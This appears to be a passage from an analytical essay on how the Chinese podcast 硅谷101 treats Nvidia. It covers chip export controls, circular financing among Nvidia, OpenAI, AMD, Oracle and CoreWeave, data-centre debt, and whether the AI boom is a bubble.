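A listener commented under the episode that China has plenty of electricity. But it lacks advanced chips, and the podcast seems to pay little attention to why. American export limits don't appear in any of the headings, or in the titles or descriptions of the 24 episodes from late May to November 2025. The speakers may have raised the subject in passing, and the video programme may have covered it, but the gap is strange for a channel with so many mainland followers.

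The United States and China both restrict the trade in Nvidia's AI chips. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that Washington halted Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Both decisions covered the H20, a deliberately weakened model, but Beijing in effect blocked it from August. In early 2026 Washington conditionally approved sales of the much stronger H200. DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, citing Reuters, reported that Chinese customs officers then told import agents the H200 could not enter the country, and that officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary.

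Chinese companies could rent large blocks of powerful chips abroad without a licence until a US Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's analysis, explains that the rule treats remote access to these chips as an export. Chinese companies with existing rental arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end them. The firm estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had already reached China.

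A founder in Shenzhen therefore can't simply order the racks the episode describes. The legal choices are mostly domestic chips, small amounts of rented capacity and whatever exceptions the two governments allow. Nvidia's forecast assumes no change, since the $130 billion it expects this quarter excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

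## Does it call the AI spending boom a bubble?

Nvidia's forecasts depend on its customers being able to keep paying, and some of them, including OpenAI, lose money. Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101) has asked more than once whether the boom is a bubble, but it doesn't say yes in any of its podcast titles or descriptions. Chen isn't known to have said so either. The closest the channel comes to an answer is a conditional one attributed to it in a machine-made summary.

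### Doubts about OpenAI

On 4 June 2024 硅谷101 released an episode on OpenAI's "deep crisis", with a title saying that excessive marketing had backfired on Sam Altman. 硅谷101 names the guest as Luo Yihang (骆轶航), founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology news outlet 硅星人, so the criticism may be his. In the episode description, 硅谷101 mentions that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and had dropped a ban on military uses from its rules. It then asks about OpenAI's "potential big landmines" (大雷), Chinese investors' term for hidden problems that could suddenly wipe out an investment.

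The episode's description doesn't mention a bubble, and the problems it lists concern trust and safety. The tags include "investment" and "economy", so money presumably came up. A year later, in July 2025, 硅谷101 described an "era of AI acquisition inflation" with plenty of money and few good projects. That is a classic sign of a bubble, although the later episode was about which AI agents were still worth investing in.

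### How the money goes round

OpenAI then signed several enormous contracts, and Silicon Valley 101 asked whether the money moving among OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and AMD was a bubble. The podcast's archive lists no such episode between mid-July and mid-December 2025, so this was probably a video. It can't predate OpenAI's October 2025 deal with AMD. Chen presents some of the channel's videos, but nothing confirms that she presented this one.

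In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The largest example began in September 2025, when Nvidia announced it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI would install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, which UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* equates to about $500 billion of capital spending. Nvidia records the OpenAI shares it receives as an asset, so making the investment doesn't reduce its profit.

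OpenAI can spend the money on buying or leasing Nvidia's GPUs, or on renting computing power from a cloud company that buys them. It agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion and CoreWeave $22 billion, according to Coinlive's *Is OpenAI already too big to fail*. Oracle books revenue as OpenAI uses its data centres, and Nvidia books revenue when Oracle buys the chips. Both entries are correct, but adding the two companies' revenue together to measure demand for AI counts some of OpenAI's dollars twice.

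Nvidia's investments seem to cover less than half of what OpenAI and CoreWeave spend on its chips. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, cites an estimate by NewStreet Research that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI will bring it $35 billion in GPU purchases or lease payments. On that estimate, Nvidia supplies about 29% of the money, and the rest has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders. Kahn also points out that CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave was worth about $3 billion, so all the money Nvidia invested had come back as revenue. This is true, but even if Nvidia had paid the full $3 billion for its stake, 60% of CoreWeave's spending would have come from elsewhere.

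Nvidia's reputation may matter more than its cash to startups building data centres. They have paid interest of up to 15%, Kahn reports, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and Nvidia's backing brings them close to the lower rate. On a loan of $10 billion, that saves at least $600 million a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's backing to parents co-signing a mortgage. Nvidia also promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, so it carries risks that its revenue figures don't show.

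In the AMD deal, by contrast, the supplier pays for orders with its own shares. OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and received the right to acquire up to 10% of the company, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*. Coinlive puts this at up to 160 million shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. At a share price of $200, they would be worth $32 billion, and OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips.

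AMD gives OpenAI shares rather than cash, so the cost falls on AMD's existing shareholders, who each end up with a smaller part of the company. American accounting rules generally make a supplier deduct the value of such shares from its revenue, like a discount. The size of OpenAI's discount depends on AMD's share price, so it grows if investors like the deal and shrinks if they lose faith in it, which is likely to be when OpenAI needs the discount most.

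According to the machine-made summary, the channel concluded that this loop speeds up growth if AI applications succeed and spreads the losses if they fail. No transcript or script confirms this, so the conclusion could have come from a presenter, a guest or the summary software.

The claim is right about losses, because if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have data centres without a tenant, and Nvidia would lose both a customer and the value of its investment. But it is too optimistic about growth. During the dot-com boom, makers of telecoms equipment lent their customers money to buy it. The top five makers' lending came to more than 123% of their combined earnings, Kahn writes, and network equipment companies lost over 90% of their value in the decade after the crash. The internet succeeded, and people eventually used much of the fibre laid during the boom, but too late for the companies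 that had financed it. For the loop to pay off, AI applications have to earn enough before the debts fall due.

### Does American growth depend on data centres?

The podcast 硅谷101 made its boldest claim about the boom in the title of an episode released on 30 October 2025: that American GDP growth depended entirely on AI data centres. The episode description added that a very small number of technology companies, together with financial giants, were having a disproportionate and decisive effect on the American economy. Neither the title nor the description names a speaker.

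The title probably refers to an estimate by Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. Fundstrat's *Are we on an AI merry go round* (2025) reports his estimate that the American economy grew by 1.57% in the first half of 2025 and would have grown by only 0.1% without AI investment. That would make AI responsible for about 94% of growth. *The AI Data Center Boom Is Warping the US Economy* (2025) describes Furman's category as investment in data centres and "software processing technology", which is wider than AI.

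Lichtenberg (2025), in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*, had already reported that data centres contributed more to growth than consumer spending did. This is possible even though consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the economy, because growth depends only on how much spending changes. If $20 trillion of consumer spending rises by 0.5%, it adds $100 billion, while a $300 billion industry that grows by half adds $150 billion.

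Without AI, some of the money, builders and electricity would have gone into other projects, so the economy would not necessarily have stood still. GDP also subtracts imports, so when an American company installs a GPU made in Taiwan, the investment and the import cancel out. "Entirely" is therefore too strong, but a sudden stop in AI spending would still hurt. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon expected combined capital spending of roughly $370 billion in 2025, and Microsoft spent nearly $35 billion in a single quarter, equivalent to 45% of its revenue.

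### Who pays, and who has the electricity?

Three weeks later, on 20 November, 硅谷101 asked where the money for this building came from, and whether an investment bubble that could engulf the whole industry was forming. The next day Web3 101, the company's podcast on cryptocurrency, released an episode with the same description and tags and almost the same length, so it was probably the same recording. In the title, Web3 101 asked whether cryptocurrency miners, who already had electricity, would be the people "selling water to gold diggers" in the AI era, a business that makes money whether or not anybody finds gold.

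The miners had large amounts of power to offer. Outlier Ventures' *AI Markets* reports that Galaxy Digital set aside 600 megawatts in Texas for CoreWeave under a 15-year agreement, and that Core Scientific was supplying CoreWeave with 500 megawatts across several sites. The average American data centre runs at 40 megawatts. Some miners now rent out GPUs, while others provide data-centre space, according to IJGlobal (2025). Providing space is safer in one respect, because a building with a power connection ages far more slowly than a chip.

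Unlike someone selling water in a gold rush, who is paid on the spot, a crypto miner that rents out its site on a 15-year lease depends on the tenant staying in business. If the tenant is CoreWeave, its ability to pay depends partly on OpenAI, so the miner is also betting that AI companies will succeed.

Much of the wider building programme uses similar arrangements. *Financing the data center boom*, a memo by Kohli and Solomakhina from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that companies finance data centres largely off their balance sheets. Typically a separate company borrows to build the data centre, a technology company leases it, and the lenders rely on the rent. This protects the technology company's credit rating but makes it harder for outsiders to see who would lose money if the tenant left.

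### The arguments on each side

The strongest argument that the boom is a bubble concerns this debt. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) argues that lenders are accepting GPUs as collateral as if they were toll roads or long-lived buildings, even though a new design or a drop in demand could quickly cut their resale value. Michigan Public (2025) reported in November that OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres, 70 times its annual revenue of $20 billion.

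Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told Michigan Public that AI's improvement had "more or less ground to a halt". He was wrong, as is clear from the models of 2026, but the argument about debt doesn't depend on that claim. Rapid progress can even hurt lenders, because better chips reduce the value of the ones they hold as security.

Nvidia itself has argued against the idea of a bubble. After a newsletter writer compared it to Enron and Lucent, cnyes reports, the company sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo denying that it invested in customers to inflate its revenue. Huang has since said that demand is real. Jim Chanos, an investor known for predicting Enron's collapse, responded to the memo by saying that Nvidia puts money into loss-making companies so that they will order its chips.

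Nvidia is more convincing than its critics on the question of fraud. Kahn worried about the deals but judged that they made up a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue. Chanos's point still holds, though, because a customer can place a genuine order it can't afford. A stronger defence is that much of the spending comes from companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, which make large profits from other businesses.

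The channel seems to give more room to the building boom than to the case that it is a bubble. The two episodes from the autumn of 2025 are mostly about the boom's size and how to fund and power it, and a possible bubble is raised as a question at the end of a description. A week later 硅谷101 asked the same question about robotics, but was more sceptical in the title, where it said that large-scale commercial use was still far off. In March 2026 the Nvidia episode leaned towards the optimists on how long GPUs last. This is thin evidence about conversations that ran for an hour or more, in which a sceptical guest may have had half the time.

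### What has happened since

Circular deals grew in 2026. DW reports that Microsoft and Nvidia also invested heavily in Anthropic, which in turn agreed to buy computing power. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* reports that in July Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio and a separate deal to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning.

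The guarantee announced on 17 August was less than half as large. Nvidia promised to pay up to $105 billion if the tenant, OpenAI, defaults, which is about as much cash as Nvidia's operations generated in its 2026 financial year, according to *The Chipmaker Turned Guarantor* (2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The circular capital stack* (2026) stresses that this is the most Nvidia might have to pay, not money it has already spent. The guarantee costs Nvidia little as long as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI stopped, Nvidia would owe billions just as it lost one of its main customers, which bankers call wrong-way risk.

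Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in the site's developer and became its exclusive supplier of AI computing, according to *The Continuity Stack* (Perera, 2026). The first 4.25 gigawatts would equal more than 100 average American data centres. Because power is short, the electricity is to come from a new $33 billion gas plant, which Japan has pledged to fund.

A week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia had announced plans with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and four other firms for more than $500 billion in financing for AI infrastructure, though Perera says the agreements were not final. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt against default rose to about $77,000, according to cnyes. At that price, lenders were more worried about a default but still didn't expect one.

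OpenAI's position is weaker. Axios pointed out in July that Nvidia makes a lot of cash while the customers it supports lose a lot. Even so, the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably file for initial public offerings, which could value them at around $1 trillion. Unlike the loans behind the data centres, money from selling shares doesn't have to be repaid, but the buyers take on some of the risk.

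So the summary's condition, that AI applications succeed, is still unresolved. Nvidia's rising sales show that companies keep buying chips, but not that AI applications earn enough to pay for them. Nvidia has also taken on more of the risk since the channel asked its question. The deals of 2025 depended mainly on OpenAI, so if rivals win its customers, the people who financed its data centres could lose money even if the AI industry as a whole does well.
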